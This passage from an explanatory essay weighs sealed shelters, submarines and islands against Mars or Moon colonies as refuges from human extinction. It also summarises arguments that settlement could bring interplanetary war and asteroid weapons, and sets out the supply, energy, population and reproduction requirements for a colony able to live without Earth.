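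The author calculates that the filters could let through no more than one microbe in 10¹⁴ if the chance of even one getting through in a year is to be kept to 1%. Four people would need at most 160 cubic metres of air a day, or about 58,000 a year. If every cubic metre held ten million microbes, about as many as in the worst dust storms, nearly 600 billion would reach the filters in a year, which the author rounds up to a trillion (10¹²). In tests at Los Alamos with plutonium dust, filters let through one part in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst. At the worst rate, about 100 of the trillion microbes would get into the tent each year. The author is fairly confident that the method can reach the required level, but cites no test at that level.

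Materials for six people would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 each, not counting labour. The author hopes that governments will keep the electricity on, and expects the shelters to protect people until they can live outside again. A commenter on *Last line of defense*, a post about the same design, objected that mirror bacteria mainly threaten the food supply, which a tent cannot protect. A Mars colony would have an advantage here, because it would have no outdoor crops to lose and a faulty filter would not let in microbes from outside.

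### Submarines and islands

Nuclear submarines solve the heat problem because cold water surrounds the reactor. They can make oxygen and fresh water from the sea, and they are hard to find. Turchin and Green propose converting one of the US Navy's Ohio-class missile submarines when it retires. They expected retirements to begin in 2029. An Ohio-class submarine carries 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles with 1,416 tonnes of supplies would support all 155 people for five years at 5 kg per person per day.

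Turchin and Green think five years is also about the longest a submarine can last without an overhaul in port, though elsewhere in the paper they estimate that a converted submarine could stay away from the surface for only six months. Few women currently serve on submarines, which would make repopulation difficult. Turchin and Green want the vessel to have a crew drawn from rival powers, fly the United Nations flag and be painted yellow, so that nobody mistakes it for a warship.

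They give these rough estimates:

| Refuge | People | Time without the surface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing submarines with extra supplies and more women in the crews | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One retired submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months, or up to 5 years on stored supplies | $100 million to $1 billion |
| One new, purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
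| Ten purpose-built submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| Refuge in space | at least a submarine's crew | not yet self-sufficient | probably above $1 trillion |

The figure for space is at least six times the highest transport estimate by Nick D and Rob S, which suggests that the cost is very uncertain. Turchin and Green give submarines only a 1% to 10% chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the catastrophe, and say this is hard to estimate. The cheapest option could be worth buying even at 1%.

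Islands can support people for much longer than submarines, but protect them less from sudden violence. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), point out that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because their quarantines worked. One of their preferred sites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 km from Réunion. It has about 45 residents, 3,000 sheep, mountains above the reach of most tsunamis and no airport. It also has no large trees, so survivors without shipbuilding supplies could be trapped there. Turchin and Green suggest combining the two, with a crew surviving the first months in a submarine and then landing on an island to farm.

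They also propose first trying to build a self-sustaining settlement on Devon Island, a cold desert in the Canadian Arctic where researchers at a small station already simulate life on Mars. They argue that if people cannot do it there, people certainly cannot do it on Mars. Success on Devon Island would prove less, because the settlers would still have air to breathe.

Larger islands could keep more of modern industry running. In *No Place to Hide*, Jehn (2026) summarises a review of 152 documents on which places would cope best with nuclear war, pandemics, loss of infrastructure and other global disasters. Australia was plausibly the most resilient country, and only Australia, New Zealand and Japan had supporting evidence in all three groups of hazards. But Jehn finds no complete refuge on Earth. Isolation helps a country keep out disease, though it also leaves the country far from help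 when its machines fail. Preparation is also patchy. Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticise a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards for leaving out global catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Whether anyone would keep the doors shut

The strongest reply to the case for shelters is that they are easier to abandon than colonies. In a debate between Nick D and Rob S, the advocate of colonies agreed that people should build shelters on Earth first. The advocate of shelters then conceded the whole debate, because a government that lost interest could easily close a shelter, whereas bringing colonists home would cost billions of dollars and take several years.

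A colony would be safe from budget cuts only once it no longer needed Earth. In the early decades, while the colony still needed cargo, a government could end it by cancelling the flights, and the colonists would have to return or die.

Isolation is a better argument for settling beyond Earth. In a comment on Nick D and Rob S's essay, John Schilling argues that long voyages and rare launch windows isolate a colony, while a shelter on Earth would have to impose the same isolation through rules. If its residents came and went freely until the day of the disaster, a disease that spread silently for weeks would already be inside when they sealed the doors. Other commenters expected crowds outside the shelter, or soldiers trying to break in.

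The Covid-19 pandemic showed that government-imposed isolation can work for a while. Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia, which served as refuges during the pandemic's first two years, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). Neither is small or especially remote from trade. Jehn reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere, although islands differ from other places in more than their isolation. Western Australia chose to reopen its border in March 2022, and China chose to abandon its controls that December. Governments would have more reason to hold out against a disease that could end the species, but they would have to recognise the danger before the disease reached them.

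A shelter could avoid relying on that warning if part of its crew were always sealed in and replacements spent weeks in quarantine before entering. Navies already do something similar. Britain has had at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969, through many changes of government, so a state can keep small, rotating crews isolated for decades when it considers the purpose important enough.

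## The case that settling space adds new dangers

The isolation that would keep a disease out of a colony might also estrange the colonists from Earth and eventually make them its enemies. This worry is central to *Dark Skies* (2020), by Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. He thinks settling space would make human extinction more likely, and wants people to stay on Earth for at least the next few centuries. Some other critics expect governments to fight over the best sites on the Moon, and others fear the tools that people would develop to move asteroids.

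### Deudney's solar archipelago

Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, expects space settlement to create a "solar archipelago" in which Earth is one island among many. This would recreate the pattern that held until about 1500, when many of the world's peoples had no contact with one another. No government would rule all the islands. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, and rival states on Earth have often gone to war under it. Deudney also claims that the civilian technology needed to spread people through the solar system has vastly more potential for violence than nuclear weapons.

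Anything that falls to Earth from far away arrives at 11 km per second or more, fast enough for each tonne to carry as much energy as 15 tonnes of TNT. A 10,000-tonne cargo ship on a collision course would carry about 150 kilotons, more than ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, although much of the ship would break up in the atmosphere. To outdo the world's nuclear arsenals, someone would have to move asteroids, so his case depends heavily on them.

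The settlements would be small and fragile, and one warhead could kill several thousand people living behind the same airtight walls. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney comparing the future solar system to the Polynesian diaspora, "with hydrogen bombs".

Earth would be much larger than a Mars colony but badly placed to fight one. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as escaping that of Mars, so Martians could launch objects at Earth with less energy than Earth would need to launch them back. Mars is also closer to the main asteroid belt. Deudney therefore expects a Mars colony to become militarily superior to Earth while its population is still far smaller, according to a passage quoted in Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. He also expects genetic engineering to divide settlers into several intelligent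 species, which might care little whether ordinary humans survived.

Even without a war, he thinks, fear of other worlds would push Earth towards a harsh, centralised world government. If that tyranny were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, though not extinction. Al Globus, an advocate of settlement, replies in *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review, that the classic totalitarian states faced no greater threats than countries that stayed free, and that North and South Korea took opposite paths in similar circumstances. His examples show that an outside threat doesn't guarantee tyranny, but it could still make tyranny more likely.

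Deudney's remedy has also drawn criticism. Fenwick (2022) objects in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* that keeping everyone on Earth would take considerable coercion, which Deudney hardly discusses. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), who openly opposes Deudney, complains that Deudney gives little reason to think his policies would turn out better than those of his opponents.

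### Torres and the fear of a first strike

The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, extended the argument to settlements around other stars in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). The article builds on the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of one another, and that this fear justifies having a state.

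Torres expects natural selection and technology to give people on different worlds different bodies and minds, while their languages, religions and politics also drift apart. Eventually they would find it hard to read one another's intentions, which would lead to a security dilemma. When one side builds defences, the other cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, so it arms itself too, and both become less safe even if neither wants a war.

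On Earth, a government can break this spiral. Torres thinks no government could do so between the stars, because a message to the planet Gliese 581 d would take about 20 years and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. Deterrence would fail too, because victims could not tell which of the huge number of civilisations in range had attacked them, and a sufficiently powerful first strike might leave nobody to retaliate. A civilisation with no ill will might then attack because it feared what a neighbour would do later. In the academic version of the argument, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres concludes that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

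Much of this does not apply to a colony on Mars, because if people lived on only two planets, the victims of an attack would usually know where it came from, and messages between the planets would take only minutes. The security dilemma would still apply, because a self-sustaining colony would need reactors, heavy rockets and probably some skill at moving asteroids, and a nervous government on Earth could not easily tell whether the colonists meant to use them as weapons.

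### The Weinersmiths' nearer worry

Deudney assumes that settlement will succeed. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, doubt that it can happen soon and think it could cause trouble anyway. Their book *A City on Mars* (2023) has chapters on how large a "plan B" settlement would have to be and on the possibility of war over space. In an interview with the investment firm Lux Capital, Zach Weinersmith agreed that it would be a very long time before a settlement could be a backup for humanity.

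The danger would begin much earlier, because the Moon has little prime land, as the Weinersmiths discuss in Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space (Cont'd)* (2026). The most attractive sites are near the poles, where a few ridges get sunlight for most of the year and nearby craters hold ice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon but does not specify how close one country may build to another's base. A quarrel over such a site would be between nuclear-armed governments and could make war on Earth more likely.

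The Weinersmiths can consistently call settlement pointless and impossible while warning that people might destroy themselves fighting over it, although *Why we should settle Mars*, a hostile review, calls this contradictory. Governments have often fought over land of little use, and they could fight over a lunar ridge long before anyone could raise a family there. But the Weinersmiths' argument does not show that such a quarrel would be likely to turn nuclear. The superpowers competed for prestige on the Moon in the 1960s without fighting over it.

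Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that early settlements might resemble old company towns, mostly in bad ways. If one employer owned the air supply, residents would find it hard to resist a reckless leader.

### Aiming an asteroid

Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. This problem would exist even if nobody left Earth.

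The most discussed method at the time was to explode nuclear devices of up to 20 megatons near the asteroid's surface. A single push that changed its speed by more than about one metre per second would break it apart, so engineers would have to steer it with several smaller explosions and check its path after each one. Sagan and Ostro thought that steering a harmless asteroid into Earth would be more difficult than deflecting a dangerous one, but not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that about 60 megatons could send the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. An asteroid 1.5 km across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons, ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

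They put the natural risk of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century, and thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher. To the objection that only a madman would do such a thing, they replied that madmen sometimes govern countries, and cited Hitler's 1945 order to destroy what Germans needed to survive. They advised mapping the asteroids, which would probably give decades of warning, and developing ways to deflect them only after finding one on a collision course.

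Part of this advice is out of date, since astronomers have mapped most of the large asteroids and NASA has tested deflection with its DART mission. The danger also weakens the case for prevention, since asteroid defence is one of the measures that critics of settlement prefer to a colony.

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, argues that asteroids would make poor weapons. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so a defender can make an asteroid miss by changing its arrival time by a few minutes, while an attacker has to get it to the right place within that interval. The defender can also push it off course again. Even a very fast asteroid, travelling at 107 km per second, would take over 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2002 that an asteroid attack would take months at best. A government that wants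 to win a war has faster and more precise weapons, and a cult that wants to kill everyone would find biological weapons much cheaper.

That argument is convincing for the next few decades, but Globus concedes that the danger may grow if people spread through the solar system. Settlers on Mars who struck Earth would not have to live through the dark years afterwards, and they might have had practice moving many asteroids for industry. Globus thinks mining would teach them little about aiming, because companies would probably send a factory to the asteroid and ship home only the refined products. He also considers how an attack might stay secret, for example if a spy falsified the records of the organisation that tracks asteroids. To guard against this, he proposes that several independent organisations do the tracking.

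Asteroids are an especially poor weapon for killing everyone. An attacker would have to hit every inhabited world before any could respond, and Globus argues that orbital timing makes a coordinated attack with several asteroids almost impossible. An asteroid attack on Earth alone might still be possible.

### Would anyone want to attack?

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so descendants who were no longer biological would probably be more peaceful. This would not help a Mars colony, whose founders would be ordinary people. It also leaves part of Torres's argument unanswered, because fear alone can create a security dilemma.

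His argument that plunder would be a poor motive for war is stronger. Defenders facing defeat could destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and there would always be unclaimed resources elsewhere. He was writing about wars between stars, but the argument also applies within the solar system. Uninhabited asteroids have iron and ice, as Mars does, so a government would gain little by conquering Martians. It could still attack them out of fear, revenge or ideology.

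Ćirković also notes that people on Earth may use technology to become very different from one another even if nobody leaves, and that enemies on the same planet can reach each other far more easily. In a later paper, *The nutshell kings* (2022), he accepts that people could use weapons between worlds, but thinks it hypocritical to worry about those wars when existing weapons can already destroy humanity's only home. This is a good reason to worry about nuclear war on Earth first, but it does not show that a colony would leave the total danger unchanged.

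In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Matthew Rendall says he thinks distance would remove the reasons for war. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have little to do with each other. The same would probably be true of Earth and a settlement near Neptune. But Bolivia has fought its neighbours Chile and Paraguay, and settlements on the same planet or moon would be neighbours. Rendall also compares the distance between planets to the ocean that once made war between Europe and the Americas impractical, but the ocean stopped protecting the peoples of the Americas once European ships could cross it.

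Another way to prevent war is to govern the settlements from the start. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) proposes a federation in which each world runs its own affairs under a shared government. He uses Deudney's concept of effective distance, the time it takes to communicate between two places. By this measure, the solar system is smaller than the United States was in 1787, because a message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks.

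The comparison leaves out enforcement. In 1787, soldiers could travel about as fast as a letter. In the solar system, an order would arrive within hours, but anyone sent to enforce it might take years. A federation could therefore settle disputes among worlds that wanted to cooperate, but it would struggle to stop one that didn't. Crawford's main point still holds, because people on Earth need better ways to restrain one another whether or not anyone settles space. If they fail, they are unlikely to do better between planets, as Deudney himself says.

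### Travel time, warning and light-speed weapons

Deudney thinks giant lasers could threaten the inner planets much as nuclear missiles threaten countries now, because the attacks would arrive in a similar time. Light takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, as the distance varies from 54.6 million to 401 million km, and a nuclear missile takes half an hour to fly between continents. He accepts that distance would prevent near-instant attacks in the outer solar system.

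How practical such a laser is depends on how much its beam spreads. The width of the spot it makes is about

w = 2.44 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L is the distance and D is the width of the mirror that aims it. With infrared light of one micrometre and a mirror one kilometre wide, the spot on Mars at its closest would be about 130 metres across. Delivering one megawatt per square metre, about a thousand times the strength of noon sunlight on Earth and enough to melt thin metal within minutes, would take about 14 gigawatts, the output of some fourteen large nuclear reactors. With a ten-metre mirror, it would take ten thousand times as much.

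| Means of attack | Earth to Mars | Earth to Pluto |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 3–22 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Object at 107 km per second | about 24 days at the average distance | about 18 months |
| Present-day spacecraft | 6–9 months | 9.5 years (the New Horizons probe, which did not stop) |
| Laser power needed, with a mirror 1 km wide | about 14 gigawatts at the closest | about 120 terawatts |

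Nobody can build such a laser today, but an industrial society in space might be able to. Its first shot would arrive without warning, so the colony would have to notice the mirror being built. The mirror would be hard to hide, but its builders could easily describe it as a power station or a telescope. Colonists would want several metres of soil overhead anyway to block radiation, and it would also protect them from the laser for a while. Their solar panels, greenhouses and cooling equipment would still be exposed. At Pluto, the same weapon would need about six times the power that humanity now uses.

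Colonists would have months of warning of a warhead sent by rocket if they saw it leave Earth. They would need to watch Earth constantly with telescopes, because a small, cold object is hard to find once its engine has stopped. A lighter antimatter warhead would be even harder to find. With that warning, a large colony might intercept the warhead or move its people to separate shelters, but a few thousand settlers with one main habitat and no interceptors could do neither.

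Ćirković argues that defenders in a war between the stars would have an overwhelming advantage, except where one side has far better technology. A young Mars colony would fall under this exception, since Earth would have billions of people and nearly all the industry. An attack on settlements in the outer solar system would take years to arrive, giving the defenders far longer to prepare. Globus points out that an invasion of Earth from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would be just as slow.

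### Whether an isolated colony is safer

Rendall expects some settlements to cut contact on purpose, perhaps because their founders left for religious or moral reasons or wanted to preserve humanity. With ten settlements in the solar system, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that at least some would. These isolated settlements might also escape dangerous information sent by radio.

A silent colony that traded with nobody, claimed nothing and threatened nobody would give others few reasons to attack it. Everyone would probably still know where it was, though, and its silence might make a fearful government suspicious. The colonists would also lose allies, spare parts and medical advice that could help them survive an accident. A commenter on Rendall's essay objects that an attacker who wanted everyone dead could send a killer probe whether or not the colonists answered the radio. Isolation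 would therefore make a colony safer from quarrels but weaker against deliberate extermination. Colonists on Mars would be months away from such an attacker, and those near Pluto about a decade away with present rockets.

### How much added danger would cancel the benefit

Even a terrible war between worlds might not cause extinction. Fenwick asks why the conflicts Deudney fears would kill every side, since the victors would still be alive. If settlers on Mars killed everyone on Earth and could live without Earth, humanity would continue on Mars.

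The balance can be put roughly in numbers. Let E be the chance that everyone on Earth dies in a century without a colony, d the extra chance that the colony creates, and s its conditional survival probability. If s is the same in both kinds of disaster, the chance of extinction with a colony is

(E + d) × (1 − s)

This is lower than E only if d is less than E × s / (1 − s). Suppose E is 1%. If s is 0.1, the colony makes extinction more likely once it adds more than about 0.11 percentage points of danger. If s is 0.9, it could add almost 9 percentage points and still make extinction less likely. But the chance that everyone on Earth dies would then rise from 1% to nearly 10%, which few people on Earth would accept.

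While a colony still needed cargo from Earth, s would be zero, so any danger the colony added would have no offsetting benefit. The colony would have little power to threaten Earth in those years, because a government could stop the cargo ships. The danger would come mainly from governments on Earth quarrelling over who owned the colony's land.

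## Whether a colony could live without Earth

A colony can save the species only if it keeps working after ships from Earth stop arriving. No crew beyond Earth has had to do this. In October 2026, Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published detailed calculations of what this would require.

### How a cut-off colony would run down

Each essential material has a usable stock, S, that changes over time at the rate

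dS/dt = P + I − L − C

Here P is what the colonists produce, I is what they import, L is what they lose because recycling is imperfect, and C is what growth ties up, such as the water that fills the pipes of a new building. The stock must never fall below S_min, the least the colony can work with. When the ships stop, I drops to zero. If losses and growth then exceed production, the yearly shortfall is D = L + C − P, and the stock lasts for

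Θ = (S − S_min) / D

years. The colony's endurance is the smallest Θ among the things it cannot do without.

Water is an example of how the formula works. A thousand people who each use 4 kg a day need 1,460 tonnes a year. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of the water it collects. At that rate the colony would lose 29 tonnes a year, and a usable reserve of 200 tonnes would last just under seven years. At 99.9% recovery it would last 137 years. If the colonists could mine 30 tonnes of ice a year, they could replace the loss even at 98% recovery, and water would no longer limit how long they survived.

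Medicine is harder to stockpile because it goes off. Turyshev cites a study of the space station's 2023 medicine kit, which found shelf-life records for 91 drugs. For 54 of them, the longest labelled life was three years or less. A drug may still work after its expiry date, but nobody can rely on it decades later. The station's portable blood analyser needs regular software updates, an access code and refrigerated cartridges that keep for six months. Colonists with a ten-year supply of cartridges could use only the first six months' worth.

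Colonists might cast their own steel and glass, but a pump stops when a part as small as its seal or control chip fails, and an oxygen plant stops when its catalyst wears out. Turyshev points out that a factory able to make 99% of a colony's equipment by weight could still depend completely on Earth for the last 1%. Spares would postpone the problem. Suppose a colony has 20 units of some machine, and each runs for 30 years on average before it fails. Eight spares would almost certainly cover five years without deliveries, but over a century the colonists should expect about 67 failures, and by then many of the spares would have aged on the shelf.

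Little would seem wrong for the first months after the last ship. Then engineers would start taking parts from one machine to repair another, closing buildings they could no longer maintain and rationing drugs. The colony could fail quickly, because its machines depend on one another. If the equipment that removes carbon dioxide failed for good, and no crops absorbed the gas, a thousand people in 100,000 cubic metres of air would exhale enough in about nine days to make themselves ill.

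Survivors on Earth who lost their factories could go back to older tools, but settlers on Mars would die without the fairly advanced industry needed to maintain their life-support machines.

### What a thousand people would need

Turyshev considers a settlement of 1,000 residents with 30 tonnes of equipment each. Half of this is industrial machinery, vehicles and tools, and the rest is farm equipment, pressurised buildings, power and cooling plant, life support and medical equipment. Replacing worn equipment takes about 1.5 tonnes per resident each year, and population growth of 1% adds another 0.3. At about 1.8 tonnes per resident, the settlement would need some 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year, more than four times the mass of the International Space Station. Turyshev chose the equipment lifetimes as planning assumptions, and his range of lifetimes gives 1.2 to 3.3 tonnes per resident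 each year.

Wear also sets a minimum speed for construction. A settlement that starts with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and adds 3,000 tonnes a year reaches its target of 30,000 tonnes in about 13 years. If it adds only 1,000 tonnes a year, it stalls just below 20,000 tonnes, because equipment then wears out as fast as it is added.

If the new equipment comes from Earth, the settlement needs an average of 11.8 megawatts of electricity. More than half of that lights five hectares of indoor crops, which turn less than 2% of the lighting electricity into food energy. Making the equipment on site raises the total to 19.5 megawatts, or 19.5 kilowatts per resident, more than ten times the average American's electricity use. Other assumptions about wear give 17 to 26 megawatts, and a less efficient industry could raise the total to nearly 60. NASA has asked companies for a lunar reactor of at least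 100 kilowatts, and agreed with the US Department of Energy in January 2026 to aim for one by 2030. Supplying 19.5 megawatts would take about 195 reactors of 100 kilowatts each.

Local production would pay for itself only up to a point. In another of Turyshev's examples, a plant makes 100 tonnes of goods a year and takes three years to reach full output. Over ten years it cuts deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Even at full output, it needs 16 tonnes of imported materials and parts each year. A company would have good commercial reasons to build such a plant, but few to replace those last 16 tonnes, which are probably the hardest things to make. Cheaper rockets weaken the incentive further by making imports cheaper. Falling launch costs, which advocates usually present as progress towards a second population, make it easier to start a settlement but also easier for that settlement to go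 on depending on Earth.

Shielding people from cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that arrive constantly from deep space, takes a lot of mass but little technology. A person on the open surface of Mars would receive about 232 millisieverts a year, roughly a hundred times the average natural dose on Earth. Turyshev plans for 10 millisieverts a year, which takes 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre, or about 63,000 tonnes per hectare. This is equivalent to a little over two metres of solid rock or four metres of loose soil. A thin cover can increase the dose, because the rays knock further particles out of the shield. Beneath a cover of 280 kg per square metre, the calculated dose is 295 millisieverts a year.

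Covering 25 square metres per resident with soil would take 157,000 tonnes for the whole settlement. Robots that placed 100 tonnes a day would need more than four years. Shipping the cover from Earth would take about 630 landings of 100 tonnes for each hectare, so the builders would have to use local soil. Once in place, the soil would need little renewal, and it would also help in a gamma-ray burst. Residents would still have to live mostly indoors. Even with a thicker cover over their homes, they could spend only about 272 hours a year outside without exceeding 10 millisieverts, compared with 2,000 hours in an ordinary working year. No one knows whether 10 millisieverts a year is safe for children who also grow up in low gravity.

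Food production takes longest to scale up. The planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt modelled a Mars settlement growing to a million people and found that it would take about a century to start growing all its own food, the same time horizon that Gottlieb uses. By Turyshev's figures, feeding a million people would require 50 square kilometres of crops under lamps, which would draw nearly seven gigawatts. Until the farms could feed everyone, the settlers would depend partly on imports and would go hungry if supplies were interrupted.

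### How many people it would take

The lowest well-known estimate of how many settlers a colony needs is 110. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, compared the working hours needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers would have. The minimum depends on how much of the work people can share. If a water plant takes 10,000 hours a year to run, ten settlers must each work 1,000 hours on it, but 110 settlers need to work only about 91 hours each. Above a certain number, everyone has enough time. Salotti says that the figure of 110 depends on one possible set of assumptions about engineering and organisation, and still needs confirmation.

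A population of 110 looks too small for a refuge. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes almost five full-time workers, after allowing for leave, training and illness. If 60 of the 110 settlers were working adults, they could staff only 12 such posts. Those posts would have to cover power, air, water, medicine and emergency repairs, and nobody would be left to farm, teach or make spare parts. Automation would help, but some settlers would have to maintain the robots.

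A group this small is also vulnerable to chance. If people live about 75 years, a group of 110 needs about 15 births a decade to replace itself. In about one decade in 17, four or fewer of those babies would be girls, and the next generation would be much smaller. An epidemic or a burst airlock could do the same damage much faster.

Inbreeding is a slower problem. Geneticists measure it with a coefficient F, which after G generations is about

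F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

where N is the effective population, roughly the number of people who have an equal chance of passing on their genes. Suppose all 110 settlers counted, which is generous because children and older people would not. After four generations, about a century, F would be under 2%. After 40 generations, about a thousand years, it would be 17%, higher than for the children of half-siblings. Turyshev calculates that keeping F at 5% over 40 generations takes about 390 effective breeders, and keeping it at 1% takes about 1,990. The total population would have to be larger.

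Studies of voyages to other stars differ widely on how many people to send. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that 98 would be enough if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000. Frozen sperm and embryos could add genetic diversity without adding passengers, as long as the colony still had a clinic that could use them. Low genetic diversity is therefore a reason to send more people, but it probably would not end a colony in its first century without Earth.

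Industry raises the required population much further, because the colony has to make its own chips, drugs, bearings and lenses, as well as the machines that make them. *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony* (2021) estimates that a colony would depend on Earth until it had several hundred thousand people, which would take 25 to 50 years or more. Musk and Gottlieb both speak of a million. Nobody has calculated the number precisely, because it depends on how much work can be automated and how few kinds of product people can live with. A colony designed around a short list of simple, repairable machines might need far fewer people than one that tried to copy a modern economy.

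A million people would also need 30 million tonnes of equipment, at 30 tonnes each. If it all came from Earth at $100 per kilogram, far below what it costs today just to reach orbit, delivery alone would cost $3 trillion. If the population grew steadily to a million over a century, with all its equipment coming from Earth, 100 passenger flights would be enough for the migrants in the final year. Their equipment, and replacement equipment for everyone else, would fill 18,100 cargo landings. The number of people a rocket can carry is therefore a poor guide to how fast a colony could grow.

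### Pregnancy and growth in low gravity

A colony dies out if its children cannot grow up healthy and have children of their own. No woman has been pregnant in space, and no mammal has completed a full life cycle there.

Experiments so far have covered only parts of mammalian reproduction and development. Turyshev describes mouse embryos that developed for four days on the space station and reached the stage just before implantation in the womb. Freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for up to five years and ten months produced healthy-looking litters when used on Earth. Pregnant rats have spent part of their pregnancies in space. None of these animals developed from conception to adulthood in reduced gravity.

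In a study published in 2026, female mice that spent 42 days in space and mated five days after returning became pregnant almost as readily as usual, but their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups over nine months. The next generation of females also had fewer eggs in reserve. The researchers could not tell whether radiation, weightlessness or the stress of launch and landing was responsible. Martian gravity might prevent some of the damage if weightlessness caused it, while a covering of soil would help more if radiation did. Whatever the cause, a healthy first generation of children would not be enough evidence that a colony could last.

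Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, which falls between two levels tested on mice in one flight experiment. Mice at 33% kept some of the muscle function that weightless mice lost, while mice at 67% kept all the muscle function the researchers measured. Lunar gravity, about 17% of Earth's, looks worse. Mice that lived at that level for 25 or 26 days had roughly 30% less spongy bone in the thigh than mice on the ground.

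Colonists might avoid the problem by making their own gravity. On Mars, a building that circled a track with a radius of 207 metres twice a minute would give its occupants the equivalent of Earth's gravity. Its floor would have to tilt by 68 degrees for them to stand upright on it. Pregnant women and children could live there while others worked outside. No one has built anything like it, and the colonists would also have to be able to replace its bearings. The gravity problem can probably be solved, but the solution would require more industry.

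### Why nobody can give a date

Some steps toward a self-sustaining colony cannot begin until others finish, so Turyshev calculates the earliest possible completion date by adding the length of the longest chain of dependent steps to the start date. With steady funding, he considers repairable habitats, pilot plants for local resources and experiments in artificial gravity credible within 10 to 20 years. Broad industry would take several decades more. He gives no date for a population that could live without Earth, because the lengths of some steps are unknown.

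The biological steps are the hardest to speed up. Turyshev thinks a first crewed trip to Mars between 2036 and 2046 is possible at best. If, optimistically, settlers conceived the first child there in 2050, that child's own children would reach adulthood around 2095, completing the first two generations raised on Mars. A colony might be able to survive before anyone had this evidence, but its founders would be gambling that it could. Animal experiments in orbit could start now and reduce the uncertainty sooner.

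Automation might shorten the industrial steps considerably, but it cannot remove every delay. In one of Turyshev's examples, better diagnosis, perhaps by AI, finds a fault in one hour instead of eight, which cuts a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the replacement part takes 30 days to arrive, saving the same seven hours shortens the total repair time by less than 1%. AI would therefore help an isolated colony most by enabling it to make replacement parts itself.

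Engineers also could not prove in advance that a colony was reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a habitat has a 99% chance of lasting a century, they would need about 30,000 years of combined operation without a disaster, for example 100 identical habitats running for 300 years each. They face the same difficulty with nuclear reactors and airliners, and deal with it by testing the parts and analysing how each could fail. The same approach could give reasonable confidence in a colony, but not the certainty people might want from a last refuge.

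### Where the plans stand in late 2026

In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX would now put building a city on the Moon ahead of building one on Mars. He said the Moon city could take less than ten years and the Mars city more than twenty, according to Коммерсантъ's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). Builders could also send cargo to the Moon far more often than to Mars.

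Musk's dates have already slipped. In February, SpaceX aimed to land its Starship rocket on the Moon without a crew in March 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (Ганиев, 2026). In a podcast interview that December, Musk hoped for that landing in 2028. 凤凰网's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026) adds that he saw a fair chance of landing people by the end of the same year. He expected Starship to reach Mars in five or six years, also without a crew at first, so that SpaceX could make sure the landing system works. Earlier, in July, he had hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within a decade (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He admitted the figure was rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been there.

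NASA's plans are smaller. *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, a 14-day test flight* (2026) describes a mission in low Earth orbit to test landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, expects astronauts to land on the Moon in 2028. NASA will not choose between the two landers until testing shows which is clearly better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. The first landing would put two astronauts on the surface for about a week. An audit in March 2026 found that SpaceX's lander would need more than ten tanker flights to fill its fuel depot, and that SpaceX had not yet demonstrated this kind of refuelling.

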